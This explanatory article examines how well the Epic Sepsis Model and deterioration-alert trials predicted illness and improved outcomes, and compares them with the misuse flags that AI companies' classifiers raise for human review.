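# The Epic Sepsis Model, hospital risk alerts and human review of AI misuse flags

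## How a risk alert is meant to prevent harm

A risk alert is a notice that software sends to a person when a case crosses a set level of risk. Hospitals use alerts to find patients who may be about to become dangerously ill. Companies that run AI chatbots use similar alerts, usually called "flags", to find people who may be using the chatbot to plan or commit harm. In both settings, the software only identifies the case, and a person usually decides what to do about it.

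Hospitals have used risk alerts for longer than AI companies have. Researchers there have found that alerts can correctly identify patients at risk without improving their outcomes. It is unclear whether the same is true of the misuse flags that staff at AI companies review.

The best-known study in the field does not support that hospital finding. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021 by Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan, tested the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals run inside their electronic records. An external validation tests a prediction model on data from outside the setting where it was developed. The researchers found that the model predicted sepsis poorly. Using past records, they examined how well its scores separated patients with sepsis from the rest, how many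 alerts staff would face, and whether alerts came before timely antibiotics. They did not compare deaths, or any other outcome, between patients whose doctors did and did not have the alerts.

The Michigan study is therefore evidence about an inaccurate model. The evidence that a model can predict well without benefiting patients comes from separate trials of alerts for general deterioration. A hospital needs a better model if its current one is inaccurate, but if the model is accurate and deaths have not fallen, the hospital has to look at what its staff do after an alert. Commentators draw broader lessons from the Michigan study. For instance, Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* uses it to argue for human oversight, though it reports the poor accuracy correctly.

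### What the software looks for

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body's inflammatory response damages its organs. One in three patients who die in a hospital has it, according to federal figures in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) notes that prompt antibiotics and intravenous fluids are associated with lower mortality. A few hours' warning could therefore help considerably. But early sepsis is hard to recognise, and Singh says in the university's account that doctors can be certain of it only after the fact.

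Clinical deterioration is the broader term for any worsening that raises a patient's risk of serious illness or death. It affects between 3% and 9% of hospital patients, according to *What Evidence is Available on Rapid Response Systems Across Europe?*, and there are usually signs beforehand. For example, 59.4% of patients have at least one abnormal vital sign between one and four hours before a cardiac arrest. According to *Implementation of a Rapid Response System in a University Hospital*, the problem historically was a failure to act on such signs in time. Hospitals created rapid response teams to fix this, made up of staff with critical-care skills who come to a deteriorating patient on an ordinary ward.

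An AI misuse flag marks a conversation or an account that may break an AI company's rules, which cover fraud, malware, threats of violence, images of child sexual abuse and other conduct. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, does much of its detection with "classifiers", which are versions of Claude prompted or trained to spot one type of violation each (*Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025). A flag may well be wrong, because people also ask chatbots about violence when they are writing fiction, studying history or frightened by the news.

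### Five steps from score to outcome

Hospital risk alerts and AI misuse flags follow the same five steps, beginning with a score. One hospital system, the Advanced Alert Monitor, estimates every hour the risk that a patient will deteriorate within the next 12 hours (Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu, *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, 2020). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses classifiers and other automated tools to analyze what its users write and how they behave (OpenAI, *Our commitment to community safety*, 2026).

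Next, the system sends an alert if the score passes a threshold. The Advanced Alert Monitor does so when the estimated risk passes 5%. Hospitals often set the threshold themselves. Kamran and colleagues report that Michigan's hospital chose a score of 6 out of 100 for its Epic alerts, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggests. OpenAI's tools flag an account or conversation when they detect signs of a violation, but the company's description of them doesn't give cut-off scores. Some tools, such as hash-matching, hardly need a threshold, because they compare a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images and return either a match or no match.

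The notice then goes to a reviewer. On a ward, a clinician judges whether the patient is really in trouble. At OpenAI, trained staff read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, find a violation or pass it on for closer review.

After judging the alert, the clinician may call the rapid response team or start antibiotics. OpenAI may close the flagged account and the user's other accounts, and it notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Some responses happen without human review. When a classifier at Anthropic detects a likely attempt to produce malware, the system can automatically add instructions that steer Claude's reply, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the reply.

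The fifth step is the outcome, which is whether the response prevents the harm. A patient who gets antibiotics an hour sooner may live, or may die anyway. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that a cluster of ChatGPT accounts had run a dating scam on Indonesian men and had probably defrauded hundreds of victims a month. Closing accounts like these takes a tool away from the scammers, but whether fewer men lose money depends on whether the scammers stop or switch to another chatbot.

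### Counting activity and counting harm

The organisation's own records cover each step up to and including the response, so these steps are easy to count. Counts of antibiotics given, teams called or accounts closed are process measures, which may or may not change along with the outcome. American hospitals have a strong reason to watch them, because a federal quality measure for sepsis rewards early treatment. A hospital could improve on that measure by giving more antibiotics sooner and still save nobody, if the additional patients treated did not have sepsis or would have recovered without the change.

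AI companies publish figures of the same type. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 bans overturned. These figures mainly measure activity, though they also indicate a little about error, since roughly one ban was overturned for every nine or ten appeals. But appeals amounted to only about 3.5% of bans, and people with a good case may be more likely to appeal, so the share of all bans that were mistaken can't be worked out from the reversals. Anthropic gives no figure alongside these for the frauds or attacks that the bans prevented. Such a figure would be much harder to produce, because a prevented attack leaves nothing in the company's logs and the company may never learn what a banned user did next.

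A system can therefore send many alerts and still fail to prevent harm, in any of three ways. The prediction may be inaccurate, staff may already have known what it predicted, or the prediction may be accurate and new to them but the response may not work. Each failure takes different evidence to detect.

### Whether the prediction is accurate

Most accuracy measures come from a table with four cells. Take an invented group of 1,000 hospital patients, 40 of whom will develop sepsis, and a model that sends an alert on 120 of them:

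| | Develops sepsis | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 24 | 96 | 120 |
| No alert | 16 | 864 | 880 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of everyone monitored who are true cases (40 of 1,000, or 4%). Sensitivity is the share of true cases that get an alert (24 of 40, or 60%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that get no alert (864 of 960, or 90%). A reviewer sees only the alerts, shown in the top row, so the figure that matters to them is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are true cases (24 of 120, or 20%). The number needed to evaluate is how many alerts staff must check to find one true case, which is 1 divided by the PPV, or five.

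Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 16 missed patients but cause more false alerts, and raising it would do the reverse. Researchers often want a single figure that does not depend on the threshold, and they usually use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also known as the C-statistic). It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen non-case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table above is not enough to calculate the AUROC. Of the 38,400 possible pairs of one true case and one non-case, the model certainly ranked 54% correctly (true case alerted, non-case not) and 4% wrongly. The ranking of the rest depends on scores that are not in the table, so the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.96.

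A high AUROC also does not guarantee a manageable number of alerts. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, compare two made-up warning scores. One has an AUROC of 0.93, and at the threshold they examine it produces 16 alerts a day per 100 patients, of which one in nine is a true case. The other has an AUROC of 0.88 but produces six alerts a day, of which one in three is a true case. The second score finds fewer of the deteriorating patients (70% against 85%), yet many wards would be better off with it. The second version of Epic's model reached AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 at four US health systems, but *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* still found a low PPV and a heavy burden of alerts. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) compares that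 version, which had an AUROC of 0.826 on one hospital system's data, with an in-house model that had 0.806, as an example of how picking the higher AUROC can mean passing over the model that would do more good.

Much of the trouble comes from the base rate, which the AUROC ignores and the PPV does not:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

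When true cases are rare, false positives can far outnumber true positives, even if the test is accurate. Romero-Brufau and colleagues give the example of an 18-year-old blood donor whose HIV test came back positive. The test caught almost every infection and had a specificity of 99.5%. But only about 2 in 10,000 women like her had the virus, so her chance of being infected was about 4%.

Serious misuse of a chatbot may be even rarer. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to someone planning violence, and a classifier has the same 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity as the invented hospital model. Among 100,000 accounts, it would flag six of the ten dangerous ones and 9,999 others, so reviewers would read nearly 1,700 flags for each true case. An AI company would need a far more specific classifier than a hospital does, or some quick way of sorting flags before people read them.

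How low a PPV is tolerable depends on the consequences of a false alarm. A doctor would reject most diagnostic tests with a PPV under 50%. Romero-Brufau and colleagues point out that for a warning score, a PPV of 50% only means briefly checking two patients for each one in danger. A false flag at an AI company can do more harm than a brief check, because a stranger reads the user's private conversation and may close the account.

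### Whether the alert tells staff something new

Lead time can mean the time between an alert and the event it predicts, or the time between the alert and when staff would have noticed the problem anyway. The two can differ widely. For example, an alert might come at two o'clock when a nurse would have spotted the problem at three and the patient's heart would have stopped at eight. The alert comes six hours before the predicted arrest but gives staff only one extra hour to act.

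A model can be accurate without warning doctors any earlier, because hospital records reflect what doctors already suspect. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained models on 42.9 million hospital stays, using basic facts about the patient and the hospital and the list of charges from the first day. The models could use the fact that a test had been ordered, but not its result, and had no pulse or blood pressure readings. They still predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used the full medical record. For example, an order for a blood test that detects heart attacks suggests that the patient may be having one, but the doctor who ordered it has already considered that. The Epic Sepsis Model has the same weakness. Its AUROC at Michigan fell to 0.47 when Kamran and colleagues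 counted only predictions made before doctors began testing or treating for sepsis.

Suppose doctors are already treating 14 of the 24 patients whom the model correctly flagged in the invented table. Sensitivity and PPV stay the same, but the alert gives doctors new information in only ten cases.

Unlike a hospital, an AI company has no nurse beside the user, so a correct flag will usually be the first its staff hear of a problem, although OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says that the company also acts on reports from users and outsiders. The person's family or the local police may already know about the problem. Whether they do matters a lot if the company's response is to call the police, but hardly at all if it is to close the account.

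### Whether the response works

An early alert can be harder to act on than a late one. *Tempo* (2025), a paper on how data scientists and experts can choose what to predict, describes two sepsis tools built by one group of researchers. The first detected patients who already showed signs of severe sepsis, and clinicians found it largely redundant. So the researchers then built one that predicted sepsis before onset, but clinicians liked it less, and it led to fewer changes in care. The patients were stable when the alert arrived, and the hospital had not specified what clinicians should do next. Flags about violence raise a similar difficulty. OpenAI keeps its criteria for contacting the police flexible because a user may never mention a target, a means or a time.

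Schuler and colleagues point out that, even when staff respond promptly and sensibly, an alert system can prevent harm in at most the true cases it flags. That maximum is 24 in the invented table, and the actual number is lower unless treatment always works. The benefit also depends on which cases the model finds. Schuler and colleagues imagine two models that each catch 100 patients and miss 100. One catches patients who are too ill for treatment to help, and the other catches patients who would respond. The two models have the same sensitivity, but only the second saves many lives. A misuse classifier could fail in the same way if most of the dangerous users it found already had what they wanted from the chatbot by the time a reviewer closed their accounts.

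A hospital cannot tell from accuracy figures which of these models it has bought. For Schuler and colleagues, the ideal test is a randomised trial in which the software sends alerts for some patients and suppresses them for others, and researchers count how many in each group come to harm. Without data on what the intervention does, they argue, past records give at most a best-case bound, unless the analyst makes strong assumptions about who benefits from treatment.

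## What the external validations of the Epic Sepsis Model measured

Epic Systems built the first version of its sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019 and measured an AUROC of 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

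### What the alerts would have caught at Michigan

Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. The score reached the alert threshold of 6 in 6,971 stays, but it never did so in 1,709 of those with sepsis. Subtraction gives the rest of the table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

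The model's sensitivity was therefore 33%, its specificity 83% and its PPV 12%. Staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis, if they checked each patient only once, at the first alert. (Eight follows from the counts and is the figure Singh gives in the University of Michigan's account, though some early news reports gave 15.) If staff went back every time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need 109 evaluations per case. Michigan's hospital paused its live alerts in April 2020, a few weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses reported getting too many.

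Wong and colleagues also looked at whether doctors had already recognized sepsis in the 843 patients. They counted antibiotics as timely if the patient got them before sepsis began or within three hours after it began. By that standard, doctors had treated 660 of the 843 in time without the model's help. An alert might have sped up treatment for the other 183, or one in every 38 stays with an alert.

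Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom the model missed got timely antibiotics anyway, so about 680 did not. Adding the 183 whom the model flagged and doctors had not treated in time makes roughly 870 patients with sepsis whom doctors treated late or not at all. The model would have sent an alert for 21% of these patients, who most needed a warning, compared with 17% of patients who never had sepsis. Doctors working without the model treated about 1,685 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis in time, twice as many as the model flagged.

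These were alerts the model would have sent. The study was retrospective and, as Kamran and colleagues mention, left out stays in which Michigan's live system could have alerted staff. This kept the alerts from influencing the care being measured, but it also means the study has no data on whether doctors would have acted on an alert, how much sooner the 183 patients would have got antibiotics, or whether any of them would have lived as a result. An AUROC of 0.63 makes a large benefit unlikely but does not prove there would have been none.

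### Why Epic's own figures were higher

Singh says that Epic did not make an error in its analysis. Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. A model built this way learns to predict the sepsis that doctors recognise, at about the time they recognise it. The Michigan researchers counted a case as sepsis if it met federal surveillance criteria, or if it had a diagnosis code plus two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours of each other.

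Another problem is that the model uses medication orders, which reflect what doctors already suspect. Epic's director of nursing informatics told Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model*, that these orders are among its 50 or so variables.

Kamran and colleagues measured how much this matters. They took 77,582 stays at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the late scores:

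| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before doctors ordered a test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model at the same hospital could thus look excellent or useless. The bottom row matters most to a doctor who wants an early warning. Its PPV of 5% is about the same as the base rate, so an alert at that stage did not indicate that a patient was at higher risk than others on the ward. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, doctors had already ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

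Some of the drop occurs because a patient's record holds less information early in a stay. To separate this from the effect of doctors' orders, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but Epic's fell further, and doctors' orders seem to explain part of the difference. The simple model's 0.51 also suggests that sepsis is very hard to predict before anyone suspects it, so removing the medication orders from Epic's model might not have made it useful.

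*Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes similar results from 2019 and 2020 data. The researchers found that the model was more accurate than older scoring tools at its highest thresholds, but it was slower and missed more cases. It appeared to predict sepsis long after clinicians had suspected it and acted.

An AI company could repeat Epic's mistake by testing a misuse classifier on how well it identifies the accounts that the company's staff banned. A high score would mean that the classifier agrees with the reviewers. Dangerous users whom both missed would count as harmless, and the results would not reveal the error.

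### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do before turning the model on. It also said they had used a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to assess more patients, and that doctors and nurses on a ward should use a higher one to reduce false positives.

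A higher threshold reduces false alerts. CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (2019) cites an Epic report in which the PPV was 16% at a threshold of 4 and 50% at a threshold of 40. But even at a threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic suggested, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Raising the threshold could only have increased that share, and it would not have changed the AUROC.

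Epic's argument about local differences is better supported. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a study of the model's first version at several hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Michigan Medicine is a large academic centre that takes many complicated cases, so another hospital could reasonably expect a better result than the 0.63 measured there.

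Epic and its critics also drew opposite conclusions from the 183 patients. Wong and colleagues took the number as evidence of how little the model added to what doctors were already doing. Epic said that the model, used in real time, would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Both readings are fair. Fewer than 183 patients might have benefited, because some alerts would have come too late or gone unanswered. The number could also be higher, since an alert might have brought antibiotics forward by an hour or two for some of the 660 patients whose treatment already counted as timely. To find out, researchers would have to compare patients treated with and without the alert, as MetroHealth in Cleveland did in a randomised test with a team of doctors and pharmacists.

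### Alerts that arrived as sepsis began

Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues studied the first version in Houston, where staff did receive the alerts (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, 2024). A warning interrupted doctors and nurses when they opened the chart of a patient with a score of 6 or more. Of 145,885 visits in 2023, 7,183 had an alert, 5,433 involved sepsis, and 2,253 had both. Over the whole visit, the sensitivity was about 41% and the PPV 31%, both better than at Michigan.

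The timing was poor, however. In half of the 2,253 visits, the alert appeared after sepsis had begun. The median lead time was zero minutes, with an 80% interval from 6 hours and 42 minutes after onset to 12 hours before it. Sepsis began within six hours after an alert, the window Epic recommends, in only 550 visits, a tenth of those with sepsis. Counting only these visits as true positives lowers the PPV to 7.6%. That calculation is harsh because it treats 1,703 alerts as false even though the patients had sepsis that began before the alert or more than six hours after it.

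Ostermayer and colleagues also simulated an alert that appeared at random. Its negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who do not have sepsis, was 98%, about the same as Epic's 97.7%. When a condition is this rare, almost any alert will score high on this measure, so a high score is a weak reason to choose one.

Because the alerts were live, they may also have changed the results. A visit counted as sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a blood culture and antibiotics and the patient's organ function had worsened by a set amount. An alert could help a visit meet this definition by prompting the orders. But if a doctor responded to an alert early enough to prevent the organ damage, the visit would not meet the definition, and the successful alert would be counted as false. Ostermayer and colleagues could not assess whether the alerts' timing affected patients' outcomes.

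### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of adding up weighted risk factors, learns from a clinical definition of sepsis rather than billing codes, and can be tuned to each hospital's own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, whose lead author is again Wong, followed it through 227,091 visits and hospital stays at four US health systems after they had switched to it. To compare them fairly, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

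| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Base rate of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV, one alert per patient | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts checked per case, next 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Alerts checked per case, next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Median lead over clinicians (hours) | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

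This model is clearly better than the old one. The researchers kept the first version running in the background on the same patients, where its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%. Staff using the new version would check four to eight patients to find one with sepsis, compared with seven to 14 for the old version. However, comparing the AUROC of 0.63 from 2021 with the 0.92 from 2026 is misleading. The old model reached 0.84 at one of these health systems, so part of the apparent progress comes from testing on different patients with a different definition of sepsis.

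The new version is also much better at finding sepsis before doctors do. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis), the AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. In the cases it caught, the model was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians. So the failure that Kamran and colleagues found in the first version seems largely fixed.

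Even so, most alerts were false, and a higher AUROC did not prevent this. MetroHealth had the best AUROC of the four in the table, but its PPV was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common there. In every 10,000 visits to MetroHealth, about 180 involved sepsis. The model caught around 108 of these, but it also sent alerts on roughly 400 patients without sepsis, even though it correctly sent no alert for 96% of such patients. If sepsis had been as common there as in Oregon, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a PPV of about 50%.

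Repeated scoring adds to the burden, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes and the median patient at Michigan got 93. For the four-hour figures, the researchers treated each score above the threshold as a separate alert and counted it as correct only if sepsis began within four hours. If a patient's score stays above the threshold for the last ten hours before sepsis, the first 24 alerts count as false and the last 16 as true. A patient whose score stays above the threshold for ten hours but who never develops sepsis adds 40 false alerts. This is how a model with an AUROC of 0.82 can require 69 checks per correct alert. No hospital would want its nurses to respond to every alert, and the researchers suggest silencing further alerts for eight hours after the first. In their simulation, this greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the PPV remained low.

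The 60% sensitivity also somewhat overstates the share of sepsis cases the model caught. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, and the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. With those cases included, the model caught about 42% of the hospital's cases before onset.

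The definition of sepsis also limits the study because it includes only patients for whom doctors eventually ordered cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised would count as a non-case, even though an alert could help that patient most. The researchers did not design the study to measure the effect on deaths or other outcomes, and call for further research on it.

### How the definition and the unit of analysis change the figures

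Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States. Clinicians never saw the scores, so the alerts could not influence who was treated. The researchers then compared the same scores, from 198,494 visits, with three standard definitions of sepsis:

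| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Federal quality measure | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

A vendor and a critic could truthfully cite AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.85, respectively, by using different definitions of sepsis. The definition with the best AUROC did not have the best PPV, because SEP-1 counts fewer than half as many patients as Sepsis-3. About nine in ten alerts or more would be false at these settings, whichever definition a hospital uses. The PPV never rose above 50%, even at thresholds that few patients reached.

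The choice of patients matters at least as much. In 68% of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department without being admitted, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis. Many were easy for the model to rank as low risk, which raises the AUROC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75 under Sepsis-3. These admitted patients made up three-quarters of the sepsis cases, so 0.75 is a better guide than 0.89 to what a doctor on a ward can expect.

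Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran and colleagues' test, which counts only scores from before doctors recognised sepsis. They report no significant loss of accuracy when recognition was marked by blood cultures or antibiotics. But when they used only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. That is well above the first version's 0.47, but the second version may still benefit somewhat from doctors' suspicions.

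An evaluation at Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital system around Boston, shows how much the results depend on whether researchers count patients or predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 hospital stays both ways in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They used Epic's general version of the new model, without local tuning, and again hid the scores from staff.

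The researchers first counted by patient, using one score from each stay. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest of the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. They also counted by prediction. For each hour of a stay, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. This gave an average AUROC of 0.62 and a PPV of 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

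Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting patients overstates the model's performance. It ignores false alerts given days before a patient developed sepsis, and researchers can choose the right eight hours only because they know when sepsis began, which a nurse looking at an alert does not. Patients without sepsis also had less time to set off a false alert, because they stayed a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis. The figures for an AI misuse classifier could likewise depend on whether the company counts accounts or conversations.

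But 0.62 is not definitive either. The four-system study and Dutta and colleagues also counted predictions, using windows of four to twelve hours, and got AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86. Local tuning probably explains some of the difference, and the method of averaging may explain more. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, so a model can do well across a whole stay partly by giving higher scores to new arrivals. Tuttle and colleagues removed that advantage by calculating accuracy separately for each hour after admission. Their figure is the relevant one for a nurse deciding which of several patients admitted at about the same time to check first. A hospital deciding which patients to put on a watch list can reasonably count patients instead.

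They also tested the eight-hour silencing that the four-system study recommends, and the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off an alert too early to count as correct, and that alert silences the later one that would have counted. Losing the later alert may not harm a patient whose nurse checked on them after the first one and kept a close watch, but a nurse who dismissed the first alert would need the second.

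## Trials in which alerts found sicker patients but outcomes did not improve

To find out whether alerts prevent harm, researchers have to withhold them for some patients. Doctors at Barnes-Jewish Hospital, a 1,250-bed academic hospital in St. Louis, did this in two trials of the same prediction model and changed who received the alerts for the second.

### Alerts to ward nurses

*A Trial of a Real-Time Alert for Clinical Deterioration in Patients* (Bailey, Chen and colleagues, 2013) tested whether an alert for general deterioration would change patients' outcomes. An earlier sepsis alert at the same hospital had led staff to give more antibiotics, fluids and oxygen. The new model used 36 variables from the previous 24 hours to estimate the risk that a ward patient would need intensive care, and calculated a new score whenever relevant data arrived. The researchers set the threshold so that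 each ward would get one or two alerts a day, and accepted that the model would then catch only about 40% of transfers to intensive care.

The researchers tested the alerts in 2011 on eight general medical wards. They ranked the wards by how many alerts each would have had in earlier years, grouped them into four pairs with similar rates, and chose one ward from each pair at random. On the chosen wards, the software paged the charge nurse, who had instructions to assess the patient and phone the responsible physician, or to call the rapid response team if the patient was clearly getting worse. On the other four wards, the software stored the alerts without sending them. Patients who set off an alert should have been about equally ill on both kinds of ward, so the researchers could compare them directly.

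The model did identify sicker patients. Of the 2,353 patients with an alert, 15.2% were transferred to intensive care and 10.4% died, compared with 2.9% and 1.2% of the 17,678 without one. Patients with an alert were 5.3 times as likely to be transferred and 8.9 times as likely to die. Alerts came a median of 25.5 hours before a transfer and eight hours before a death.

Paging the nurses made no detectable difference. Among patients with an alert, 127 of 1,194 (10.6%) died on the wards with paging and 117 of 1,159 (10.1%) on the wards without it. Transfers were also similar, at 16% and 14%. A standard calculation that treats patients as independent puts the effect of paging between about 17% fewer deaths and 34% more. The real uncertainty is somewhat greater because the researchers randomised only eight wards.

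This model had limited accuracy. Its sensitivity for transfers to intensive care was 41%, so 512 of 870 transfers happened without an alert. Its PPV was 15%, so staff had to check six or seven patients for each one who was transferred. The model had performed better on past records, with an AUROC of 0.88 and a specificity of 97.6%, but its specificity fell to 89.6% in live use. One likely reason is that the researchers had developed the model on a single 24-hour window per patient, whereas the live version scored patients throughout their stay, giving each many chances to set off a false alert.

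Bailey and colleagues suggested that the response to the alerts might have been too weak. They had relied on nurses to phone physicians but did not check whether the nurses did so or whether the calls changed treatment. If few calls changed treatment, patients on the two sets of wards received much the same care.

### The same alerts to a rapid response team

The hospital tried a stronger response in early 2013. *A Randomized Trial of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alerts* (Kollef, Chen and colleagues, 2014) again used eight medical wards but randomised individual patients. Of 4,731 people admitted, 571 set off an alert. For 286 of them, the software sent the alert to the mobile phone of the rapid response team's nurse, who had no other clinical duties and had to respond within 20 minutes. For the other 285, it hid the alert from all staff. The nurse, a doctor in training and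 a respiratory therapist could together order closer monitoring, arrange drugs, fluids or oxygen, move the patient to intensive care, or discuss whether a patient near the end of life wanted such treatment.

Among patients whose alerts reached the team, 17.8% went to intensive care and 7.3% died, compared with 18.2% and 7.7% of patients whose alerts did not. But the first group left hospital sooner, after an average of 8.4 days instead of 9.4.

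The team changed some aspects of care. It phoned patients' own doctors more often (for 28.7% of patients, against 19.6% in the control group), and more patients had their blood oxygen monitored. But only 32.2% of the alert group got new antibiotics within 24 hours, compared with 42.5% of the control group. Kollef and colleagues could not explain this, since infections were about equally common in both groups. The team may have talked doctors out of unnecessary antibiotics, or the difference may be due to chance, because the researchers compared 17 aspects of care. A hospital that judged its alerts by antibiotic orders would have considered the trial a clear failure, although the alert group did no worse than the control group.

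The trial was also small. Kollef and colleagues recruited enough patients to detect a fall in transfers from 20% to 12%, but would probably have missed a much smaller one. Only 43 patients died. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death with alerts runs from about half to nearly 1.8 times the control group's odds, so the trial could not show whether the alerts saved lives.

Transfers to intensive care are hard to interpret as an outcome. If a team finds a deteriorating patient early and moves them to intensive care before a crisis, the alert has worked, but the transfer still counts as a bad outcome. Kollef and colleagues thought that deaths within 30 days would have been a better measure.

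### A risk display with no required response

In *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) tested a display of risk scores on an 85-bed ward for heart patients at the University of Virginia. The software combined heart and breathing signals with laboratory results and vital signs, and updated each patient's score every 15 minutes. Under the trial's protocol, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021), the researchers divided the ward into 14 groups of about six beds and every two months chose at random which groups would show the scores. They trained the staff and suggested that a nurse assess any patient whose score rose by two or more within three hours, but they did not require any action.

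The trial covered 10,422 inpatient visits. Patients whose scores spiked stayed in hospital for 6.8 days, against 3.4 for others, so the score reflected how ill they were. But Keim-Malpass and colleagues found that the display did not increase the number of hours patients went without dying, having a cardiac arrest, or needing emergency surgery, intubation or transfer to intensive care.

That comparison is weaker than one would expect from the number of visits, because clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with the display, and the researchers stopped counting patients once they were moved. If a patient in a bed without the display started to worsen, a nurse moved him to a bed with it, and his heart stopped that night, the arrest would count against neither group. Moves like this take the patients most likely to come to harm out of the group without the display and make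 those beds look safer than they were, which could hide a real benefit of the display.

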